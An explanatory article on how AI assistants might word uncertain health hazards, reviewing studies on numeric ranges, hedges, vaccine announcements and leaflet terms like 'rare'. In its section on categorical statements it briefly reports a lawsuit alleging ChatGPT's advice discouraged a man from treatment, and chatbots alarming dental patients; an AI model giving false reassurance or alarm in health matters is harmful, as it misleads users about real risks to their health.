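# How AI assistants should express uncertain health hazards to laypeople

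## What an uncertain hazard is and the ways to phrase it

An uncertain health hazard is a drug, food or exposure that may harm people, but the evidence does not settle whether it does or how often. Examples include a sweetener that raised concern in one animal study and a medicine that a few patients took before falling ill. Doctors, regulators and journalists have long described such hazards to laypeople, who now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about them. An assistant can call something safe or dangerous outright, weaken the claim with a word like "may", give figures, or describe how good the studies are. The choice can affect what people understand, whom they trust and what they do, and a phrasing that improves one of these may worsen another.

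*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked about regular use and found that 29% turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In another Pew survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, only 22% said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

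### One question, five answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement is safe. Doctors have reported three cases of liver injury in people who took it. Nobody knows how many people take it, and nobody has compared them with people who don't.

| Phrasing | Answer | What the user learns | What the answer leaves out or invents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reassurance | "Yes, it is safe." | What to do | Leaves out the three reports; invents a finding of safety |
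| Flat warning | "No, it damages the liver. Avoid it." | What to do, and which organ is at stake | Invents proof of cause; leaves out how little evidence there is |
| Verbal hedge | "It may harm the liver in some people." | That liver injury is possible | Leaves out how likely it is and where the doubt comes from |
| Numeric range | "Between 1 and 3,000 in every million users suffer liver injury from it." | How small or large the chance could be | Invents the number of users, among other things |
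| Evidence quality statement | "The evidence is very weak: three case reports, no comparison with non-users, no count of users." | Why nobody can give a reliable figure | Leaves out how serious the injuries were and what to do |

Flat reassurance and flat warning are both categorical statements, meaning they express no degree or doubt. The reassurance presents a lack of research as a good result. The warning presents three coincidences in time as cause and effect, although people who take no supplements also get liver injuries. Both statements are easy to follow but harmful when wrong. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports complaints about both reassurance and alarm from chatbots. A Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. A dentist describes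 patients who arrive already worried about extensive dental work because of a chatbot's comments on a photo of their teeth.

A verbal hedge such as "may harm the liver" avoids both errors and is almost never wrong. But it is nearly impossible for a user to act on, because it could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten million.

The range looks like the most informative of the five, so it is worth seeing where its figures come from. Let *N* be the number of users, *c* the share of the three reports in which the supplement really was the cause, and *r* the share of such injuries that doctors report at all. The chance of injury per user is then

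chance = 3*c* / (*r* × *N*)

and nobody knows any of the three quantities. With a million users, full reporting and one true case out of three, the chance is 1 in a million. With 10,000 users, three true cases and one injury in ten reported, it is 3,000 in a million. Neither set of guesses is absurd. If *c* is zero, the supplement does no harm and the whole range is wrong. A reader sees none of this, only two figures that look like measurements.

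Readers also differ over what a range means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study in which Johnson and Slovic told people that a chemical in drinking water gave them a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of cancer. They presented this as the most likely figure, within a range from zero to 10 in 1,000,000. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. Some users of the supplement might likewise take 3,000 cases per million as the correct figure, although that end of the range rests on the most pessimistic guesses.

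The evidence quality statement contains nothing made up, but a user deciding whether to take a pill tonight still has to work out what weak evidence implies. That is not obvious, because weak evidence of harm is compatible with both no harm and a great deal of harm.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Risk is the chance that a given person comes to harm at a given exposure. A garden pond is a hazard, and the risk of drowning in it is considerable for an unattended toddler but close to nil for an adult who stays away from it. It is unclear whether the supplement is a hazard at all, and its risk can't be quantified until that is known.

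Specialists use the word "risk" in more than one way. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, point out that in epidemiology it means the probability of an event, while in environmental science it means the hazard multiplied by its probability. They therefore write "probability" throughout. A layperson who reads "there is a risk of liver injury" about a supplement can't tell from that sentence whether it refers to what the supplement can do or how often it does it. Official labels can cause the same confusion. Van der Bles and colleagues note that processed meat and cigarettes are in the same cancer hazard class because the evidence of a link is similarly strong for both, not because they are equally dangerous.

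### Four things a user might not know

Even if we knew that exactly 1 in 10,000 users of the supplement suffered liver injury, no user could tell in advance whether they would be the one. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. It comes from chance, so more research on the injury rate would not remove it. Research could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge.

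Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed how people communicate epistemic uncertainty and divided it into two levels. Direct uncertainty is about the fact or figure itself, such as whether a supplement injures the liver and whether it does so in 1 user in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, such as whether three case reports can support an estimate.

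For direct uncertainty, they list nine forms of expression, from most to least precise: (1) a full probability distribution, (2) a summary of one, such as a 95% confidence interval, (3) a rounded figure or range, (4) a predefined category, (5) a qualifying word such as "probably", (6) a list of possibilities, (7) a bare mention that uncertainty exists, (8) no mention of uncertainty, and (9) an explicit denial that there is any. Four of the five supplement answers fit on this scale. The range is third, the two flat answers are eighth, and the hedge is fifth or seventh, depending on whether "may" is read as a qualifying word or only as a mention of uncertainty. The evidence quality statement doesn't fit because it expresses indirect uncertainty. Medicine has a separate scale for that called GRADE, which rates the evidence behind a claim from very low to high quality.

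Uncertainty can be high at one level and low at the other, which is the main reason to keep the two separate. The review quotes a summary of trials of immunotherapy given after cancer surgery or radiotherapy. The best estimate was a 6% lower rate of death, with an interval from 17% lower to 6% higher, and the summary rated the evidence as high quality. So good studies had left open whether the treatment helped. The reverse happens when a badly designed survey yields a narrow interval around a wrong figure. Experts can sometimes include the quality of the evidence in the interval by judging how far a study's flaws might have shifted its result and widening the interval to match. The calculation for the supplement did something similar, but it also shows the method's limit, because evidence this poor makes the interval so wide that it is little more informative than "we don't know".

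An assistant's answer may also be wrong about what the science says, a doubt that did not arise in the 2019 review. The assistant may have the number of reports wrong, or have confused the supplement with another of a similar name. This is model uncertainty, where "model" means the language model and not, as in the review, a scientific model of the world. The closest idea in the review is its distinction between the people who assess uncertainty and the people who communicate it, who may have little to do with each other. Its example is the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry later found that the dossier had not conveyed the warnings in the original intelligence assessments clearly enough. An assistant makes the same kind of error when it turns "three unconfirmed reports" into "linked to liver damage".

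When an assistant writes "I'm not sure," it may mean that the science is unsettled or that the assistant is unreliable on the point. Asking a pharmacist is the right move in the second case but gains the user little in the first, because the pharmacist does not know either. An assistant can also be reliable in saying that the evidence is poor. Users who cannot tell these situations apart risk overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. A KFF poll found that 44% of US adults are not confident they can tell true from false health information from chatbots, while 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly are confident they can. The poll did not test their actual ability.

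### Health literacy and numeracy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. Numeracy is the ability to work with numbers, including converting a percentage to a count of people. A large minority of adults has trouble with both. NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) gives results from a 2023 international test of working-age adults. In numeracy, 34% of US adults scored at Level 1 or below, the bottom of the scale, up from 29% in 2017. In literacy, the share rose from 19% to 28%. The test covers reading in general, so the literacy figure is only a rough guide to how many people would struggle with a drug leaflet.

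OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) describes adults at Level 1 as able to do basic calculations with whole numbers or money, understand decimals and find a single piece of information in a table. Deciding whether 1 in 800 is more or less than 0.2% requires rather more skill than that.

Many people struggle to understand even a simple percentage. Bruine de Bruin and Slovic (2021), in *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world*, analysed a 2019 poll of more than 150,000 people in 141 countries. Interviewers asked whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than, or the same as 1 out of 10. The share of people who answered wrongly or gave no answer was 32% in high-income countries and 76% in low-income countries.

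Small chances are harder still, and professionals struggle with them too. *Talking about Risk, UncertaintieS of Testing IN Genetics (TRUSTING)* reports a short test of 53 health professionals, mostly senior surgeons, oncologists, nurses and genetic counsellors. When told that a drug causes an allergic reaction in 1% of people, 51 could say how many people out of 1,000 would have one, but only 36 could turn a 1 in 1,000 chance into a percentage. The supplement's whole range, from 1 to 3,000 in a million, is below 1%, where these mistakes are common.

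According to earlier research summarised in *Too Worried to Judge*, people with low numeracy estimate chances less accurately and are swayed more by how a message is framed and how its numbers are presented, so a phrasing that works for one group can fail for another. Van der Bles and colleagues describe small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths, with a confidence interval. The interval confused the women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the better-educated groups were more accepting of it and generally wanted patients to see it. An experiment on university students would have found only this more accepting reaction.

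### What the studies measure

A researcher testing the five supplement answers would have to decide what counts as success. The researcher could ask readers how many injuries the answer mentioned (recall), how likely they think an injury is (estimated chance), or how worried they are. Researchers have called both estimated chance and worry "risk perception", although they are different. The researcher could also ask how much readers trust the figure and, separately, the source that gave it, whether they would take the supplement (intention), and whether they are taking it a month later (behaviour).

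No phrasing is best for every outcome. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most basic lesson of a project that sorted the research on health numbers by format, reader's task and ten types of outcome. Its clearest example is the choice between relative and absolute risk. "This doubles your risk" is a relative risk, a comparison of two shares, while "2 in 10,000 people instead of 1" gives the absolute risks. The relative version affects people's intentions more, but the absolute version leads to more accurate arithmetic. A communicator could therefore cite good evidence for using the relative version to get people to act or the absolute version to help them understand.

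The "1 in X" format has similarly mixed effects. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected on this, a chance written that way, such as 1 in 20, seemed larger or more worrying than the same chance written as 5% or 5 in 100. The format also has more influence on what people intend to do. But people find it harder to tell which of two chances is larger, because a bigger number after "1 in" means a smaller chance.

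People can like a format without understanding it well. *The Lure of Beauty*, a study of 160 students in Granada, found that people choose between displays of statistics largely by how attractive they look, not how well they understand them. *Advances in Healthcare Human Factors and Informatics* describes a study of flu dashboards that generally made people feel more susceptible to flu. Making the dashboards interactive did not improve recall or the intention to get vaccinated, and sometimes made recall worse. User ratings of a chatbot's answers should probably be read with caution, since they may reflect how appealing the answers are more than how well users understand them.

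When a drug is known to harm 1 in 1,000 people, a researcher can compare readers' estimates with that figure. Nobody knows the true figure for the supplement, so a message about it can at most be calibrated, meaning that the strength of its words or figures matches the state of the evidence. If the message makes more readers intend to avoid the supplement, that can't be judged good or bad until someone knows whether the supplement harms people. Readers may also show ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer options with known chances to options with unknown ones. An accurate "nobody knows how often this happens" may therefore affect them much as a warning would. They might switch to a rival product for which there are no reports of liver injury because nobody has looked for it.

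It is hard to say how often this happens with health messages because few researchers have measured it. In 2019, van der Bles and colleagues knew of no study of what happens when a communicator omits or denies uncertainty, and they left the effects of statements about evidence quality for separate treatment. Their review therefore contains little about the effects of three of the five supplement answers. Ancker and colleagues, who searched the literature on single probabilities up to 2020, tabulated 465 findings on perceptions, trust, preferences, intentions and behaviour. Only 29 of these concerned ways of showing uncertainty, and only one of the 29 measured what people intended to do or did.

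## Certain and uncertain announcements about COVID-19 vaccines

In late 2020, governments were about to offer people vaccines that hardly anyone had received outside a trial. A minister could state how well a vaccine worked with or without adding that the figure might change. In 2019, van der Bles and colleagues knew of no study of what happens when a communicator leaves uncertainty out, but the pandemic led several teams to run one.

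Most of these studies were designed to test the common argument that unqualified reassurance may gain compliance today but loses trust if the facts change. In the usual experiment, participants read an announcement and answer questions about it, then read worse news and answer the same questions again.

### A vaccine that works less well than promised

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine on the news. This was in November 2020, before most people had heard how well any real COVID-19 vaccine worked. Half the participants were told that the vaccine was 60% effective, that there was "a very good chance" it would work for them, and that it would significantly drive down infections. The other half were told that it was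 between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, that there might be things "we don't know yet", and that it was still the best option available. All participants then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and learning that the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective.

Before the bad news, people who had heard the certain announcement and people who had heard the uncertain one trusted the representative about equally and were about equally willing to get the vaccine (*d* = 0.01 for both, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations). The bad news lowered trust and willingness in both groups, but more among people who had heard the certain announcement. Their extra loss was modest, at *d* = 0.34 for both trust and willingness (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56 for each). If we pick one person at random from each group,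 the one who heard the certain announcement will have lost more trust about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

The bad news itself affected trust far more than the wording did. The fall in trust common to both groups had a partial eta squared (a measure of how much variation an effect accounts for) of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the extra fall after the certain announcement. The evidence for an effect of wording is also stronger for trust than for vaccination intention. After the bad news, the groups differed by 0.34 standard deviations in trust but only 0.20 in intention, and the difference in intention was not statistically significant.

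In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 UK residents on 22 December 2020. Batteux and colleagues had changed several things at once between their two announcements, whereas this survey gave everyone who read about effectiveness the same best estimate and varied only the accompanying information. One group read that the manufacturer's tests showed the vaccine to be 90% effective. A second group also read that the true figure was very likely between 83% and 97%. A third group read the estimate, the range and two reasons for the range: any sample has a margin of error, and the trial had included nobody under 12 or over 85. Later in the survey, participants read that the manufacturer had revised its figure to 83%, the bottom of the range.

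Three other groups read about serious side effects instead. The single figure was 2 in 10,000, the range 1 to 6 in 10,000, and the revised figure 6 in 10,000. The table shows how much willingness to get the vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 6, differed from that of people who saw only the single figure. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What people read besides the single figure | Willingness before the revision | Willingness after the revision | How much less it fell |
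|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: range | +0.16 | +0.28* | 0.12* |
| Effectiveness: range and reasons | +0.01 | +0.21* | 0.20* |
| Side effects: range | +0.15 | +0.21 | 0.05 |
| Side effects: range and reasons | +0.11 | +0.18 | 0.07 |

The last column is the fairest measure of protection, because some groups were already slightly keener before the bad news. Announcing a range reduced the drop in effectiveness ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, close to what Batteux and colleagues found.

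Stedtnitz and colleagues think this happened because the range had prepared people for the lower figure. Of those who had seen only "90%", 84% rated the revised vaccine as less effective than the manufacturer had led them to expect, compared with 61% of those who had seen the range. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in the Batteux experiment the bad news (40%) was well below the announced range (50% to 70%) and the uncertain announcement still protected trust. The admission that some things were unknown may have protected trust there, or people may have taken the range as a sign of honesty.

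### A side effect that turns up later

The Batteux experiment was about a benefit, but a person who asks whether a drug is dangerous wants to know about harm. Stedtnitz and colleagues had weaker results on harm, where neither version of the range did much to slow the fall in willingness after the rate of serious side effects tripled.

The small size of the numbers may be part of the reason. Among people who had seen only "2 in 10,000", 36% rated the new rate of 6 in 10,000 as about what they expected. That rate still looks tiny, and the manufacturer's update called it "a tiny, tiny proportion". All three groups in this half of the experiment had also read at the start that tests showed the vaccine to be safe, so both the single figure and the range came with flat reassurance.

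People who were given reasons, including that side effects might appear after the few weeks of follow-up, initially rated the vaccine 0.15 points less safe than others did, a difference of borderline significance. Their ratings then fell by 0.15 points less after the bad news, so their final ratings matched everyone else's.

*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, came closer to testing a flat "it is safe". The study's 800 participants read an invented announcement in which a public health authority denied that a new COVID-19 vaccine was linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. Undark's interview with Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), describes the four versions. One was unequivocal, one mentioned uncertainty without explaining it, and two explained it by saying either that few people had received the vaccine so far or that tracking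 patients' outcomes was messy. Participants then read new evidence that the statement had been wrong. Stating the uncertainty protected trust in the authority, and explaining it did no apparent harm.

Here the uncertain wording did help when the announcement was about a harm, perhaps because readers are more likely to notice a link that the authority had just denied than a change from 2 to 6 in 10,000. The two teams also asked about different things. Dries and colleagues measured trust in the authority, while Stedtnitz and colleagues concentrated on beliefs about the vaccine and willingness to have it.

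### What openness costs at the time

Expressing uncertainty had almost no downside at the first step of these experiments, but being open about a vaccine's known faults did have one. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, PNAS, 2021) compared vague reassurance with open description of a hypothetical vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The vague texts called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable". Some of the open texts stated drawbacks, such as the vaccine being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

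Stating the vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance of it but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe stating the drawbacks as barely more damaging to people's willingness to be vaccinated than the vague text, so an official who chose the vague text would have lost trust for very little gain in acceptance. The text that stated the drawbacks gave definite facts about both benefits and harms, so the experiment tested the effect of withholding bad news rather than withholding doubt.

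A side comparison in the Stedtnitz survey suggests that mentioning a rare harm puts people off a vaccine, but adding doubt about how rare it is does not put them off further. A control group of 538 people read only that the vaccine was on offer. Compared with this group, people who read the single figure for serious side effects were 0.67 points less willing to have the vaccine, and people who also read the range were 0.51 points less willing. These differences are several times larger than any effect of adding the range. Reading about effectiveness produced no such drop. Someone who asks an assistant whether a vaccine can cause facial palsy has already thought of the harm, so reading about it probably reduces their willingness much less.

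A trial published in PNAS Nexus in 2022 tested whether people trust informative messages more than persuasive ones. In April 2021, The Communication Initiative reports, 2,928 UK adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines, including a persuasive one adapted from the National Health Service website. The researchers also wrote a balanced message that covered benefits and harms, disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misperceptions in advance. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. The Communication Initiative quotes the researchers' conclusion that writers who want to maximise their influence may lose the trust of some readers, particularly those who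 already disagreed.

This is one of the few experiments that included a statement about evidence quality. The balanced message differed from the persuasive one in several ways, so we can't tell how much that statement contributed.

More generally, readers' existing opinions seem to affect how they respond to uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected expressions of doubt to reduce people's trust in evidence that supported what they already believed. If so, a user who is sure that a vaccine is harmless may dislike a hedge that a worried user finds honest. Both British vaccine surveys used online panels, and more than half of the participants in each had degrees. Stedtnitz and colleagues concede that a more hesitant group might have reacted worse to the ranges.

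On average, expressing uncertainty has almost no immediate effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had null results individually. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes one exception, an experiment in Spain about a hypothetical H7N3 flu outbreak. Participants trusted the Ministry of Health less when its director expressed uncertainty, even when the director added that nobody has perfect knowledge of a health risk. Batteux and colleagues suspect that the wording lowered trust because it was purely verbal and very uncertain ("we are not sure exactly how effective it will be"). In their own experiment, the representative gave a range and still recommended the vaccine.

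### Whether the argument holds outside an experiment

Everyone who read the second part of these experiments learned that the evidence had changed. Outside them, it may not change. Let *p* be the chance that new evidence overturns the reassurance, *b* the trust that an uncertain wording saves if that happens, and *c* the trust it costs on the day. The uncertain wording comes out ahead on trust when

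*p* × *b* > *c*

Batteux and colleagues found a *b* of 0.34 standard deviations. At that value, announcing uncertainty would be worth an immediate loss of trust of 0.05 if the chance of a reversal were above about 15%. Their best estimate of *c* is practically zero, in which case almost any chance of reversal is enough. But with 328 participants they could not exclude a loss of 0.2, which would require a chance of nearly 60%. The pooled result from 28 studies makes a loss that large unlikely for most messages. This calculation gives equal weight to trust now and trust later, which a government in the middle of an epidemic might dispute.

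None of these experiments estimates *p*, and no single value fits all hazards. It is presumably much higher for a vaccine that volunteers received a few weeks ago than for one that doctors have used for decades. Reversals happened during the pandemic. Batteux and colleagues mention the reports of blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which severely damaged trust. US officials first advised that face masks were unnecessary and ineffective, and weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told all Americans to wear them in public. *Closing the Gap on COVID-19 Vaccinations in First Responders and Beyond* reports that such changing information was a major theme when US first responders explained why they trusted no source.

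However, the mask case does not clearly show that sounding certain was the problem. The original advice was partly an attempt to manage a shortage of protective equipment, so people may have resented the hidden motive more than the confident tone. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* notes that, during the pandemic in general, authorities were not always candid about why they changed a message, and people sometimes felt the messages were untruthful.

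The argument also holds only if people return to the same source. Participants in the experiments had to, since the researchers asked them about the same representative or vaccine a few minutes later, but elsewhere people can turn to other sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports on University of Pennsylvania surveys in which Americans shifted their trust to other organisations as the CDC changed its statements. Jamieson, the researcher quoted there, regards this as a sign of public intelligence. The shift suggests that people keep track of a source's record, as the argument requires, but also that a source can lose trust without leaving its audience worse informed. Still, some of the distrust may spread to other agencies. In a poll that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes, trust in state public health agencies fell from 80% to 66% between 2025 and 2026, and trust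 in local ones from 82% to 70%.

KFF figures on monthly use show that many users return to AI assistants, but these users may not find out that an earlier answer was wrong. When a health authority changes its advice, the news reports it, whereas an assistant that told a user in March that a supplement was safe does not normally contact that user in September when a study finds otherwise. Batteux and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own design, which is that over a real delay people may forget what they first heard and so never notice a conflict. If so, false reassurance might barely reduce trust in the assistant, while the user goes on taking the supplement. The case against false reassurance would then have to rest mainly on the harm to the user and not on the assistant's reputation.

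It is also unclear how much these announcements change what people do. Neither Batteux and colleagues nor Stedtnitz and colleagues observed anyone getting or refusing a vaccine. Stedtnitz and colleagues accept that people's answers about a hypothetical vaccine may reflect their feelings about it more than their plans. In their survey, the bad news lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 0.14 points on average, while it lowered perceived safety by 0.24 and perceived effectiveness by 0.27, so people changed their opinions more than their intentions. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier work on investment forecasts in which people lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out wrong, but did not withdraw their money.

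*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed people about real announcements. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, 265 reported that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265 felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainties and harms, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. These answers are weak evidence about causes, because people who already distrust a vaccine may look for reasons afterwards. They do suggest that adding information about uncertainty will not help much if it makes the message harder to follow.

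Gretton and Mastroianni also know of no research on whether hearing about uncertainty repeatedly affects trust. This gap matters for AI assistants because a frequent user might read several hedged answers in a week.

### When the evidence is strong

The best case for flat reassurance comes from vaccines and autism, where a reversal of the scientific conclusion is very unlikely. The CDC used to state on its website that there is no link between the two, a conclusion supported by a large body of research. In 2025, at the behest of the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the agency changed the page to state that studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

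Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested both versions in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in Science. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, they divided 2,989 US adults into three groups, who read the old text, the new text or neither. Readers of the new text, which expressed uncertainty about a harm, judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get them. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar across political affiliations. There was no later reversal whose impact the uncertain text could have softened.

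"Not ruled out" is true of almost any exposure, since no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. When researchers have examined a question for years, the phrase suggests far more doubt than there is. In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken warns that even a moderate fall in willingness to get vaccinated can have serious consequences for public health if it lasts. The researchers accept openness about uncertainty but want it to be in proportion to the evidence as a whole.

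The new text combined a hedge with an allegation that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, so this is not a test of uncertainty alone. An allegation of misconduct could lower trust in a health agency even without the hedge. An experiment with the hedge but not the allegation would show how much each contributed to the effect.

Böhm's and Dries's participants read statements of the same form, in which an authority denied a link between a vaccine and a disease, but the research behind the denials differed. The research on the new vaccine covered few people and had patchy follow-up, so an authority that left this out was overstating what it knew. For autism, a plain "no" accurately reports the evidence, and a hedge is misleading. An assistant that adds the same cautious phrase to both answers would be well calibrated about the new vaccine but badly calibrated about autism.

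Gretton and Mastroianni likewise suggest presenting a united front where experts agree, but warn that this may backfire with sceptical audiences. In a study of environmental policy, news of greater expert agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who did not, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion to them.

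## Words such as "rare" and "common" for drug side effects

For many drugs, researchers have counted how often side effects such as rashes and headaches occur, so leaflet writers know the chances and only have to express them. This makes leaflets a good place to test verbal probabilities, which are words such as "rare" or "likely" that describe a chance.

Doctors often use such words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another, family doctors described the risk of heart disease with numbers or graphics in 27% of visits. Some doctors believe patients can't use numbers or would rather not have them.

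### The European scale and how people read it

In 1998 the European Commission issued a guideline on medicine leaflets that assigned a frequency band to each of five words, so that "rare" would mean the same range of chances in every leaflet. The bands in the table come from *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), and the lay estimates are averages that Andreadis and colleagues pooled across studies. The last column divides the lay estimate by the top of the band, which gives the smallest factor by which the estimate could be wrong.

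| Word | Meaning on the European scale | Average lay estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 60% | None (within the band) |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 59% | At least 6 times |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 18% | At least 18 times |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10% | At least 100 times |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | No pooled figure | |
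| Not known | The data do not allow an estimate | No pooled figure | |

Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of 145 such terms, all in English and about health. Laypeople's average estimates ranged across groups from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". "Rare" means a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a reader who takes it to mean 7% overestimates the risk by a factor of 70 to 700.

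Individual answers varied even more, from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common". So one reader may think a "rare" side effect is more likely than another reader thinks a "common" one is. Adding "very" to "common" raised the average estimate by only about one percentage point.

Part of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. Someone who answers in whole percentages from 0 to 100 cannot write 0.05%. In one of the reviewed studies, 262 women attending breast cancer check-ups could choose only from chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000, which is within the European band. Because they could not choose chances above 1 in 100, this proves little about what they would have written unprompted, but it shows that the answers depend on the options.

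Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, reversed the test by giving patients a frequency and asking them to pick a European word for it. Only 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare", the official word, and 34% called it "uncommon". For 1 in 200, 29% chose the official word, "uncommon", and 45% chose "common". These patients were mostly one step off, towards words meant for more frequent effects. This is surprising because people who call 1 in 200 "common" should take "common" to mean a smaller chance than the Commission intended, yet people in the other studies took it to mean a much larger one. People seem to work out a figure for each word from the information in front of them rather than rely on a fixed one, so the factor of 70 is better taken as a sign that the error is large than as a measurement of it.

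### Leaflets with words, numbers or both

Randomised trials avoid much of this difficulty, because both groups answer on the same scale and only the leaflet differs. Büchter and colleagues pooled ten such trials by two British research groups, whose main investigators included Berry and Knapp. Participants read a short drug leaflet that gave the frequency of side effects in either words or figures, then estimated how likely the side effects were. Those who read words gave higher estimates than those who read figures, by 32 percentage points for "very common" side effects, 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

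In one of the trials, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) studied 120 patients who took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages.

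Numbers reduced people's errors but did not eliminate them. The 2.1% is still more than 20 times the top of the "rare" band, and in the trials that reported how many people gave the correct chance after reading a number, between 9% and 50% did. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, found the same tendency in 244 people who read exact chances for four invented medicines and rated their own risk well above them. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since the researchers had told them that the figures were averages and personal risk could differ.

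Readers were also more satisfied with numbers, by 0.48 points on a six-point scale. With numbers, their stated willingness to take the drug was higher by 0.39 points when the side effect was rare, 0.90 when it was common and 1.45 when it was very common. Büchter and colleagues consider these effects small to moderate. Even "rare", which a leaflet writer presumably expects to reassure, made people less willing to take the drug than the number did.

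However, the trials measured stated willingness, not behaviour. Participants answered straight after reading, mostly about a drug they would never take, and no trial followed them up. Büchter and colleagues doubt that changing the wording alone could detectably alter what patients do, and cite an earlier review in which telling patients about benefits and harms had no significant overall effect on behaviour. Yang and colleagues searched for studies of leaflet rules up to July 2026 and found none that directly showed fewer medication errors, adverse drug events, hospital stays or deaths.

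One trial in their review went beyond opinions and gave everyone a placebo. Of the people who read the usual statement of how many users get side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positively framed version. Kube and colleagues looked for a similar effect with an inert cream that supposedly caused itching, but only 11% of 179 people reported an itch, and the framing made no significant difference. Both experiments compared messages that stressed having side effects with messages that stressed avoiding them, so we can't tell from either whether "common" makes people feel worse than a number does.

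The Making Numbers Meaningful project has graded the research on this choice as a whole in two reviews. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers recall, and the second review, also by Ancker and colleagues, covers most outcomes.

| Outcome | Words compared with numbers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance and worry, European words | Higher with words | Strong (12 findings) |
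| Perceived chance and worry, other words | Different, but in no predictable direction | Strong (6 findings) |
| Intention to act | Words have more influence | Strong (10 findings) |
| Preference | People prefer numbers, alone or with words | Moderate (13 findings) |
| Telling two chances apart | Easier when a number accompanies the word | Weak (1 finding) |
| Recall | Unclear | Insufficient (1 finding) |
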